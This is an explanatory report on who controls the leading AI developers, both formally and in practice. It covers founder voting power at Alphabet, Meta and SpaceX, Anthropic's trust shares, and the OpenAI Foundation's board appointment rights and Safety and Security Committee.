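# Who controls the leading AI developers, on paper and in practice

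## What it means to control an AI developer, and how to test for it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level available at the time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026), along with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. At each of them, a few people can decide what the company builds, what it releases and who runs it. Identifying them requires looking at both formal authority and de facto control. A person or body has formal authority when law, a charter or a contract gives them the right to make a decision. They have de facto control when they can settle the decision in practice, whoever holds the formal right.

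The people who control a developer on paper often also control it in practice. When they don't, the paperwork is a misleading guide to who is in control. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but he had the job back four days later, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

### From shareholders to managers

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, who runs the business with other managers. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law applies to these relationships. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company or directs those who do. Holders of a majority of the votes can remove any or all of the directors without cause, though they normally need cause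 if the directors serve staggered terms. A majority of the directors must attend a board meeting, and a majority of those present decides. So on a board of seven, four can hold a meeting and three of those four can bind the company, unless its bylaws or its charter (the founding document, which fixes the rights of each kind of share) require more. The bylaws or the board also determine how the company chooses its officers, including the chief executive.

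Shareholders can't manage the company themselves. Someone who owned nine-tenths of a developer would still have no right, as a shareholder, to order an engineer to stop a training run. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, explains that only the board has day-to-day authority, and that every US state has such a rule. The owner would have to elect directors willing to give the order. Shareholders must also consent to some major transactions. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide, says courts will not second-guess a board's decision if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and acted with care and in good faith, even if the decision proves unwise, so an unhappy shareholder usually does better to replace the board than to sue it.

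### Share classes, trusts and nonprofits

A share class is a group of shares with its own voting and economic rights, which need not be proportional. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed on May 20, provides for one class with one vote per share and another with ten. At that ratio, a founder with a tenth of all the shares can outvote everyone else combined. Holders of the ten-vote shares also elect a majority of the board by themselves, and SpaceX expected its chief executive, Elon Musk, to hold enough votes to choose the remaining directors too. The formal chain of control from shareholders to board to chief executive is intact, but Musk elects the directors who could dismiss him.

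Delaware law lets a charter give any class of shares its own directors, and then only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. The holders need no financial stake in the company. Anthropic created such a class for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary filing of October 26, the trust's shares carry no economic rights and no vote on general shareholder matters, yet the trustees elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which include electing the other directors. OpenAI uses a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, for a similar purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation has special rights to appoint every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC,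 although it owns only 26% of that company by Stokel-Walker's account.

The label "controlled company" is little help in working out who controls an AI developer. Stock exchanges use it for a listed company in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, and such a company may skip some exchange governance rules. SpaceX and Anthropic both describe themselves this way in their filings, but SpaceX's founder can pick the whole board, while Anthropic's founders pick a minority of it.

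### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so benefits shareholders financially, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). PBC status therefore broadens the goals directors may pursue but doesn't change who elects them.

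It also gives outsiders almost nothing to enforce. Under the PBC subchapter of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, directors owe no duty to the people whom the public purpose is meant to help. Only shareholders can sue over the balance the board struck, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 for its November public offering, so about 24,100 shares would have been enough at that price. The standard also favors directors. A director who makes an informed decision without a personal conflict meets the duty unless no person of sound judgment would approve the decision, and owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict.

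A Delaware judge first applied these rules on July 29, 2026, in a case that Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) describe in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A private PBC short of capital had taken convertible debt from two existing investors. Converting the debt would raise their ownership from roughly 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued. In a conventional company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The judge held that PBC directors must instead balance all three sets of interests, and he dismissed the claims. The shareholders had complained mainly about how the directors tested the market, so it is still unclear how a court would treat a board that neglected its public purpose.

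Leaving PBC status has also become easier. In 2020 Delaware stopped requiring a supermajority vote to do so, Cooley notes, so the status lasts only as long as those who can change the charter want to keep it. xAI, then a Nevada company, gave up its equivalent status in May 2024. It was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

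### Why the better-informed subordinate often decides

*The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means, is the classic study of how people can have rights over a company but little power over it. They argued that once a company's shares are scattered among thousands of small holders, no holder has much reason to organize against the managers, who in effect choose their own board. *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931) had already sorted the 200 largest American corporations by type of control: complete ownership, majority control, control by legal device, minority control and management control. Founder shares with ten votes each are one such legal device. At SpaceX, they prevent a split between owner and manager, since one man is both. At OpenAI and Anthropic, most of the people who hold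 the appointment rights do not run the business, so the separation Berle and Means described returns in a new form.

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained how a subordinate can end up deciding even when a superior has the right to overrule him at any time. Their term "real authority" means effective control over decisions, or de facto control. In their model, a principal, say a board, and an agent, say a chief executive, face several possible projects without initially knowing which are good. With some effort, the board learns the payoffs with probability *E*, and the chief executive learns them with probability *e*. If the board learns them, it picks its favorite project. If it doesn't, it accepts the chief executive's proposal, because a blind choice might be much worse. The board always has the same formal right to decide, but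 the chief executive's choice prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the board informs itself a fifth of the time and the chief executive nine-tenths of the time, he settles 72% of decisions and the board 20%; in the other 8%, neither knows enough to act.

How much this costs the board depends on how far the two want the same things. Its expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *B* is the profit from the board's favorite project, *g*(*E*) is the cost of informing itself, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of *B* it can expect from the chief executive's favorite. With *α* near 1, rubber-stamping is cheap and sensible. With *α* near 0 the board gives up nearly everything when it defers, and has good reason to do its own homework. But the more often it overrules, the less effort the chief executive puts into finding good projects, so close supervision has a price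 as well.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give subordinates more real authority, including when a superior is overloaded, a decision is urgent, or several superiors must all agree before they can intervene. They also show that a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the board's will withhold information, since a well-informed board would overrule him more often. The release of a new AI model can meet most of these conditions at once, because employees run the tests, directors read a summary, and a competitor may be about to launch.

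This is theory, with no measurements behind it, and it assumes that the board gives way because it would rather have the chief executive's project than none. That assumption matters a great deal for safety. In a footnote, the two economists consider a board that knows one of the candidate projects would do harm. If the relevant facts can be verified, that board can refuse approval until the chief executive shows that his proposal isn't the harmful one. So directors who are willing to accept no release keep some power even when they know far less than the people seeking approval.

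### Five decisions and seven steps

Five decisions are worth tracing at every developer: dismissing the chief executive, releasing or withholding a model, allocating computing power, changing the charter, and selling or merging the company. Under corporate law, the board normally dismisses the chief executive, and a new charter or a merger generally needs approval from shareholders as well as directors. Releases and computing power are ordinary business, which the board may decide itself or leave to managers. Both matter because the computing budget determines whether a safety team can run its experiments, and nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it up, are public.

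The tracing goes in this order:

1. **Count the votes.** Work from a final prospectus or a recent annual filing, and write down its date. SpaceX's draft of May 2026 had a blank where Musk's percentage should be.
2. **Trace the board appointments.** Establish who appoints each director, who can remove each one, and who appoints the appointers. These rights can sit in different places. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, points out that the Foundation alone can appoint OpenAI Group's directors but shares the power to remove them.
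3. **Read the contracts.** An investor or a supplier of computing power may have a veto that appears nowhere in the charter.
4. **Find who signs off on releases.** The answer may lie in a company policy. From Anthropic's prospectus, Stokel-Walker could not readily tell who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model.
5. **Compare the paper with actual decisions**, above all those in which the people with formal power and the people with practical power wanted different things.
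6. **Check who can overrule the company from outside.** OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it completed its 2025 restructuring.
7. **Measure the concentration.** The smallest deciding group is the fewest people who together can commit the developer to a given decision. The smallest blocking group is the fewest who together can stop it.

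The order matters because a later step can overturn an earlier one. At Anthropic, the founders do not choose who fills most of the board seats, but anyone who stopped after counting votes would conclude that they choose the whole board.

### Disagreement and anticipation

The fifth step is the hard one, because most decisions aren't evidence of who controls a company. Suppose a developer's chief executive wants to release a model, all five directors agree, and the model is released. The board may have made the decision, or it may have been willing to approve anything she proposed. Now suppose that four of the five directors vote to hold the model back for more testing, and she releases it anyway and keeps her job. That is evidence that she controls releases, whereas if she had backed down, it would have been evidence that the board does. In 1958, the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed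 a similar test for claims that a hidden elite runs a city or a country. The test is to find decisions on which the supposed rulers and everyone else wanted different things, and see who regularly got their way.

Such cases are scarce, and the known ones are unrepresentative. Companies rarely publicize their internal disputes, so outsiders tend to learn of those that ended in a resignation or a lawsuit, while a dispute that a board won quietly may leave no public trace. A single dispute is also weak evidence of who controls other kinds of decisions, since a chief executive who gets her way on releases may still be unable to sell the company.

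Anticipation makes control even harder to detect, because a power can influence decisions without anyone using it. Suppose a trust has been able to replace a developer's board for five years and has never done so. The chief executive drafts a plan to move computing power from safety research to a new product, hears that the trustees would replace the directors who approved it, and drops the plan. The board never votes on it, and the minutes don't mention it. An outsider would see the same inactivity if the trustees were paying no attention to the company.

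Some evidence can still distinguish the two cases. Drafts, emails and sworn testimony may show that managers changed a plan because they expected an objection. Managers may also behave differently when the trust's membership changes. It also helps to know whether the trustees would learn of a plan in time to intervene, and what they would lose by doing so. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who would lose a lot by reversing a subordinate's decision, and so does it only when even more is at stake. A power can therefore be real even if it has gone unused for a long time. But if dismissing a chief executive would also drive out most of the staff, he can take the threat less seriously, and so should anyone assessing it. Without evidence of this kind, an unused power is best described as "untested".

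### Legal form and parent company

The table is current as of early December 2026. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026), and Anthropic closed its own offering on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI filed confidentially in June for a possible listing (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026).

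| Developer | Legal form | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (OpenAI Group PBC) | Delaware public benefit corporation | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the board |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation, listed on Nasdaq | None |
| Google DeepMind | For-profit company | Google, itself part of Alphabet |
| Meta | For-profit company, listed | None |
| xAI | For-profit company | SpaceX, a listed Texas corporation |
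| DeepSeek | For-profit company | Affiliated with High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund |
| Alibaba Cloud (Qwen models) | For-profit company | Alibaba Group |
| Z.ai | For-profit company | None |

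## Counting shareholder votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Founders hold most of the shareholder votes at the companies that control Google DeepMind, Meta's AI work and xAI. Elon Musk has about 82% of the votes at SpaceX, xAI's parent, and Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% at Meta. At Alphabet, Google's parent, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have 52.7%, though neither has a majority alone. Each founder's ownership stake is much smaller than his share of the votes.

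### From shares to votes

All three companies have Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. If a holder has *a* Class A shares and *b* Class B shares, and the company has *A* and *B* of them outstanding, the holder's fraction of the votes is

(*a* + 10*b*) / (*A* + 10*B*).

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 5,823,665,113 Class A shares and 835,779,041 Class B shares as of April 6, which together carried 14.18 billion votes. Page had 389,051,160 Class B shares and no Class A, so he had 3.89 billion votes, or 27.4%. Brin's 358,939,978 Class B shares and 37,469 Class A shares gave him 25.3%. The asset manager BlackRock had nearly as many shares as Brin, about 357 million by its last report, but they were Class A and carried only 2.5% of the votes.

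A founder who owns every Class B share has a majority of votes when 10*B* is greater than *A*, that is, when Class B makes up more than one-eleventh (9.1%) of the two classes combined. Alphabet's founders can hold a majority with an even smaller stake in the company because Alphabet also has Class C shares, which have the same economic rights but no vote. Alphabet uses Class C shares for staff pay, which dilutes the founders' ownership but not their voting power.

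Page and Brin each own a small share of Alphabet's equity. Alphabet had about 12.1 billion shares of all classes at the end of March. Alphabet's *Director's Dealing 2026* (2026), a report of Brin's share transactions, shows that he had roughly 360 million Class C shares in February, which brings his total stake to about 5.9% of the company. Page's stake must be at least 6.4%, because an agreement described in Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) requires each founder to keep at least as many Class C shares as Class B.

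Alphabet sold new shares in June, including about 40 million Class A shares to the public and Berkshire Hathaway. That reduced the founders' combined share of the vote by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If the founders keep their shares, Alphabet would have to issue roughly 740 million more Class A shares, worth about $260 billion at the June price, before they lost their voting majority.

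### Meta and SpaceX

*Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI, puts Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes above 61%. At its annual meeting on May 27, 2026, Meta counted 1.758 billion Class A and 342.3 million Class B shares present, carrying 92.19% of all votes (Meta, 2026). Meta therefore had about 5.62 billion votes in total, and the Class B shares at the meeting carried 60.9% of them. So the 61% figure is right if Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Class B. Open MIC, a nonprofit that campaigns on shareholder rights at technology companies, says he owns 90% of Class B, which would give him about 55% of the votes if all of Class B was present. He has a majority either way. RankRed's *Who Owns Meta in 2026?* (2026) puts his economic share at 13.3%, close to the 13.5% that the meeting figures imply.

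Published figures for Musk's voting power differ partly because SpaceX revised its draft prospectus several times. In April, The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported that he had 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. The May 20 draft gave him 85.1% of the votes before the offering, from 12.3% of Class A shares and 93.6% of Class B. The June 3 draft, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), contains two figures for his share of the votes after the offering. The ownership table shows 84.4%, which includes 350 million shares that Musk could acquire by exercising options. The cover shows 82.4%, counting only shares already issued, or 82.3% if the underwriters buy all the extra shares offered to them.

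The lower figure is the better one. SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, as the draft had assumed (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). When the sale closed, SpaceX (2026) announced that the underwriters had fully exercised their option to buy more shares. This left Musk with 82.3% of the votes and about 46% of the equity.

Musk may not get to keep some of that equity. About 1.3 billion of his Class B shares are restricted stock that depends on his continued employment and on targets for SpaceX's market value. A billion of them also depend on a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people, and the rest on data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Musk can already vote all of these shares, which carry about a fifth of SpaceX's votes. Without them, he would have about 78% of the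 votes and 40% of the equity.

| Holder | Company | Votes | Economic share | Date of vote count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | Alphabet | 27.4% | At least 6.4% | April 2026 |
| Sergey Brin | Alphabet | 25.3% | About 5.9% | April 2026 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | About 61% | About 13% | May 2026 |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | 82.3% | About 46% | June 2026 |

Outside investors hold most of the economic share in all three companies, but they can't win a shareholder vote at Meta or SpaceX without the founder, or at Alphabet without at least one of its two founders. Economic share is therefore a poor measure of control at these companies, though people often use it as one. Votes and economic stakes are even more separate at Anthropic, where the founders' 50.1% of general votes comes from a single share that is not part of their economic stakes.

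### One founder or two

At Meta and SpaceX, one man can decide any question that requires a simple majority of all shareholder votes. At Alphabet, Page and Brin have that power only if they vote together. If they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide the outcome. Page would need another 22.6 percentage points of the vote to win, nearly half of what those shareholders hold, and Brin would need slightly more.

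### Musk's separate hold on the board

SpaceX's Class B shareholders have the right to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which means five on a board of eight. This right doesn't depend on the ten-to-one count. The Council of Institutional Investors objected in a letter to SpaceX that the right lasts as long as a single Class B share remains outstanding (CII 2026). Musk could therefore fall below half of the overall vote and still choose most of the board, provided he kept a majority of Class B. At Alphabet, Class A and Class B shareholders elect all the directors together every year, so the founders would lose influence over the board if their share of the overall vote fell.

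The charter described in SpaceX's June draft also protects Musk's job. Nobody can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive without a majority of the Class B votes, and he holds that majority, so even the seven other directors together would need his consent to dismiss him. He can remove any of them without giving a reason by signing a written consent, with no meeting or advance notice. The Class B holders must separately approve certain mergers and any charter amendment that changes their rights.

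This is a much stronger position than an ordinary voting majority. A majority shareholder who is also chief executive can normally replace a board that turns against him, but the board may dismiss him first. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman before anyone could stop them. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss their chief executive in this way.

### Exchange rules and Texas law

SpaceX plans to use the exemptions available to controlled companies, so its compensation and nominating committee, which will oversee executives' pay and recommend board candidates, doesn't have to consist entirely of independent directors. SpaceX describes only two of the three expected members as independent. The third is Antonio Gracias, whose investment firm's funds held 6.7% of Class A shares after the offering. Meta also fits the definition of a controlled company, because Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes.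 Neither of Alphabet's founders has enough votes alone to make it a controlled company, and its main board committees are fully independent, according to its proxy statement.

For control of SpaceX, the exemption makes little difference, because even independent directors would owe their seats to Musk. The state of incorporation has more effect, since it determines what a dissatisfied minority can do in court. Alphabet is a Delaware corporation. SpaceX is a Texas one, and its bylaws use options in Texas law that make shareholders' lawsuits difficult:

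- Anyone suing on the company's behalf must own at least 3% of its shares, alone or with others. At the offering price, that was about $53 billion of stock.
- A shareholder who challenges a director's business decision must prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers.
- To put most kinds of proposal to a vote, shareholders must hold $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares for six months, and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Everyone other than Musk has less than 18%, so nobody can meet that condition without soliciting Musk.

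### When a founder sells or dies

At Alphabet, a Class B share generally becomes a one-vote Class A share when its owner sells it or dies. As an exception, either founder can leave the other control of his votes, but those shares lose their extra votes nine months after his death. On the April figures, Brin would then have about 34% of the votes if Page had died, and Page about 36% if Brin had. The founders would no longer have a majority, but the survivor would still be by far the largest voter.

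The founders also can't sell down their economic stake while keeping all their votes. Under the agreement on Class C shares, if a founder ends up with more Class B than Class C shares, the excess Class B shares automatically convert to Class A. The agreement generally lapses once Page and Brin together hold less than 34% of the votes.

SpaceX's Class B shares convert on an ordinary sale too, but the exceptions are much wider. They cover transfers to family members, to certain trusts and nonprofits, and for some kinds of succession planning. SpaceX can also issue new Class B shares to Musk's family. Musk could therefore pass his ten-vote shares, and control of the company, to his heirs, who could elect a majority of the board even if they had no role in founding or running SpaceX. He has agreed not to sell any shares for 366 days after the offering, with limited exceptions.

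### What a majority can't order

The rule that shareholders can't manage the company themselves hardly affects Musk or Zuckerberg in practice, because their jobs let them give orders. Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of SpaceX, and Zuckerberg signs the letter to shareholders in Meta (2026) as founder, chairman and chief executive.

Page and Brin are employees and directors of Alphabet, but Sundar Pichai is chief executive. If they wanted Google to withhold a new model and Pichai refused, their 52.7% of the shareholder votes would give them no right to instruct him or the engineers. They hold two of the ten board seats, so they would need four other directors to vote with them if the full board attended a meeting. Failing that, they could use their shareholder votes to remove directors, with or without cause, and elect others who would give Pichai the instruction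 or dismiss him. That process is slow and public, and the model might be released before it was finished.

Some commitments also bind shareholders who hold a majority of the votes. Alphabet's agreement on Class C shares came from a 2013 court settlement with shareholders who had sued over the creation of that class. Page and Brin can change it only if independent directors who own no Class B shares recommend the change and every director except the two founders then approves it. Any one of those directors can block the change, although the founders can vote that director out.

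### Google DeepMind and xAI inside their parents

Google DeepMind has no public shareholders of its own. Google is a wholly owned subsidiary of Alphabet, and Pichai is chief executive of both. Formal authority runs from Alphabet's shareholders to its board, then to Pichai, and then to the head of Google DeepMind, who can keep the job only as long as the people above allow it. Alphabet accounts for its frontier-model research separately from Google's advertising and cloud businesses, under what the Alphabet prospectus calls "Alphabet-level activities", but this financial reporting category gives the laboratory no right to refuse an instruction.

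Registering a laboratory as a separate company wouldn't change this by itself. A subsidiary can sign contracts, employ people and owe debts in its own name, but a parent that owns all the voting shares elects the subsidiary's directors and can replace them. To be independent, a laboratory would need some protection that its parent couldn't take away, such as a board majority chosen by someone else.

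xAI lost its separate ownership on February 2, 2026, when SpaceX acquired its holding company, X.AI Holdings. xAI had itself bought the owner of the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX treats both deals in its accounts as transactions between companies under common control, because Musk controlled the companies on each side. The merger therefore left the same man in charge of xAI, while giving SpaceX's shareholders an economic interest in it. It even turned a stock award that xAI had granted Musk into SpaceX shares, and SpaceX later replaced these with ten-vote restricted stock, the portion now tied to data centers beyond Earth. Anyone who runs xAI day to day answers to SpaceX's chief executive, and an appeal over his head would go to a board that he elects.

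## Who appoints the board at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, so shareholder votes reveal much less about control than they do at Meta or SpaceX. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also make up the company's entire board, so most of the people who appoint the company's directors are appointing themselves.

### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, managed by the nonprofit, and capped investors' returns. Any profit above 100 times an investor's original stake would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and leave the nonprofit to run charitable projects. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed for changes. The restructuring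 OpenAI completed on October 28, 2025 removed the profit caps, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the board.

At that date the Foundation held 26% of the company's equity, Microsoft about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI. Later figures are less certain. Microsoft still had about 27% at the end of March 2026, according to a post on Bubbles about its financial results. A leaked ownership table described by The VC Corner shows investors committing $122 billion in a round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion. The table is labelled a reconstruction rather than an official disclosure, so the individual stakes it lists are uncertain. The $852 billion valuation is more reliable, because it equals the $122 billion of new money plus the $730 billion valuation that Quartz (2026) gives for the latest round.

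If OpenAI issued all the new shares and the Foundation bought none, the Foundation's stake fell to roughly 22%, worth about $190 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) gave a similar valuation of close to $200 billion in September. The 26% figure that commentators still quote is therefore probably out of date. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it would receive.

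### OpenAI's Class N stock

The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from a separate kind of share, Class N common stock, so it would appoint the same number with 22% of the equity as with 26%. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and can also remove them, as long as the Foundation holds this stock.

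Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which cites the company's charter. They can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on the present board.

The shareholders' right to remove directors is hard to use. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes with the Foundation's 26% against them, or about 86% with 22% against them. Either way, they would need Microsoft's votes. Even if they removed a few directors, the Foundation would appoint the replacements. The Foundation's board, by contrast, can remove a director by its own vote.

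The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- agree to a sale of the company or of material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that vote on directors, with exceptions for some Class B shares
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

Without these approval rights, the company could have diluted the Foundation's power by issuing new shares, or merged it away.

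The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the board (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock. A sale is plausible because a charity with nearly all its wealth in one company has good reasons to diversify and needs cash for grants. It would still affect control, because the Foundation would lose the ordinary votes that help protect its chosen directors from removal and would have less to gain financially from the company's growth.

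These rights can protect incumbents as well as a mission. *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reported that in February 2025 OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to defend against a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, the main effect of the appointment power is to strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. Microsoft has separate contract rights, but the Class N stock prevents it from turning its large stake into board seats.

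### Dismissing the chief executive

Before the restructuring, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. The bylaws of October 2025 require a vote of two-thirds of the company's directors who are not employees, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The analysis comes from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

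Altman is the only employee on the company's board, so eight directors can vote on his dismissal. Six must agree, which means three can block it. The Foundation could get around them by using its power to appoint the company's directors. If five of the eight wanted to dismiss him, they would need only one more vote on the Foundation's board, where they also sit, to have six out of eleven. If an ordinary majority is enough there, they could then replace one of the three opponents with someone who would vote for dismissal. The higher threshold makes a dismissal slower and more conspicuous, but it doesn't protect Altman from a determined majority of the Foundation's board.

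### What the attorneys general obtained

The Foundation has no shareholders, and its board fills its own seats. The main outside check on it is the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered there, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state. California set out its terms in a memorandum it signed with OpenAI, and Delaware set out its terms in a statement of no objection. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that because of the concessions he would not oppose the recapitalization plan in court.

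The most important concession is that, on safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, benefits all of humanity. On other matters, directors can strike the usual balance that Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation.

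Much therefore depends on which decisions count as safety and security, which the agreements don't fully define. Postponing a launch to run more tests on a dangerous capability surely counts, but lobbying against a safety law might not. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering such lobbying.

The Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over the company's products. It is part of the Foundation's board, not the company's, and oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions.

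OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Outsiders know that the committee can stop a release, but not whether its approval right also covers, for example, internal tests of unreleased models. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but doesn't need his permission.

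Similar notice rules protect the Class N stock. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice has no effect until it includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine them. The memorandum doesn't let him veto the change, but he would have at least three weeks to prepare a lawsuit. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes. Neither OpenAI nor California can end their agreement alone.

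The company must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So a committee that needed engineers to examine a model would have a strong claim to them if the Foundation's directors backed it.

### Eleven people on two boards

Nine people sit on both boards:

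- Bret Taylor, who chairs both
- Sam Altman, the company's chief executive
- Adam D'Angelo
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Adebayo Ogunlesi
- Nicole Seligman
- David Vélez
- Robin Vince.

Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano sat only on the Foundation's board as of October 2026, when critics of the restructuring published *OpenAI Report Card*, a review of its first year. Vélez and Vince, who run financial companies, joined both boards in July.

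Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The agreements bar the committee's chair from the company's board but let him attend all meetings of the board and its committees without a vote. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other information they get about safety and security. As a Foundation director, he can vote on who sits on the company's board, and as committee chair he takes part in decisions to halt a release.

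Christiano joined on September 9, 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, studying how to make AI systems act as people intend, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation says he sits on Kolter's committee and, like Kolter, is a non-voting observer of the company's board. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

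His appointment filled a seat that the attorneys general had required. Delaware's terms called for at least two directors outside the company's board within a year, including the committee's chair. California's terms called for at least one "current" Foundation director, in addition to the chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI described the plan as having a second director "transition" to that position, which suggests that someone would leave the company's board. Instead, the Foundation added a new director, and all seven original directors who sat on both boards stayed on both. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement, about six weeks before the deadline, but calls it the bare minimum.

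Kolter and Christiano can do little alone on the Foundation's board. Six votes make a majority at a full meeting, so the two would need at least four colleagues from the company's board to remove any of the company's directors. The nine directors who sit on both boards can outvote them on everything. Kolter and Christiano have more power on the committee, because it can act on a particular model without first replacing anyone. But the agreements require only the committee's chair to stay off the company's board, so other committee members may sit on both boards.

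### Whether the nonprofit can check the company

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry" and presents the shared membership as a way to avoid fragmented governance. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, likewise said that the nonprofit keeps control and that safety comes first. This view has a legal basis. Directors who sit on both boards have different duties on each, and when they act for the Foundation, they must serve its mission and the public. An attorney general could sue them if they left an unfit director in place or let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons.

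The critics doubt that people can supervise themselves, whatever their duties. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Bracy and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations that pressed California to intervene. *OpenAI Report Card* quotes its publishers' May 2026 letter to Bonta, in which they argued that the board structure lacked enough safeguards for independent oversight.

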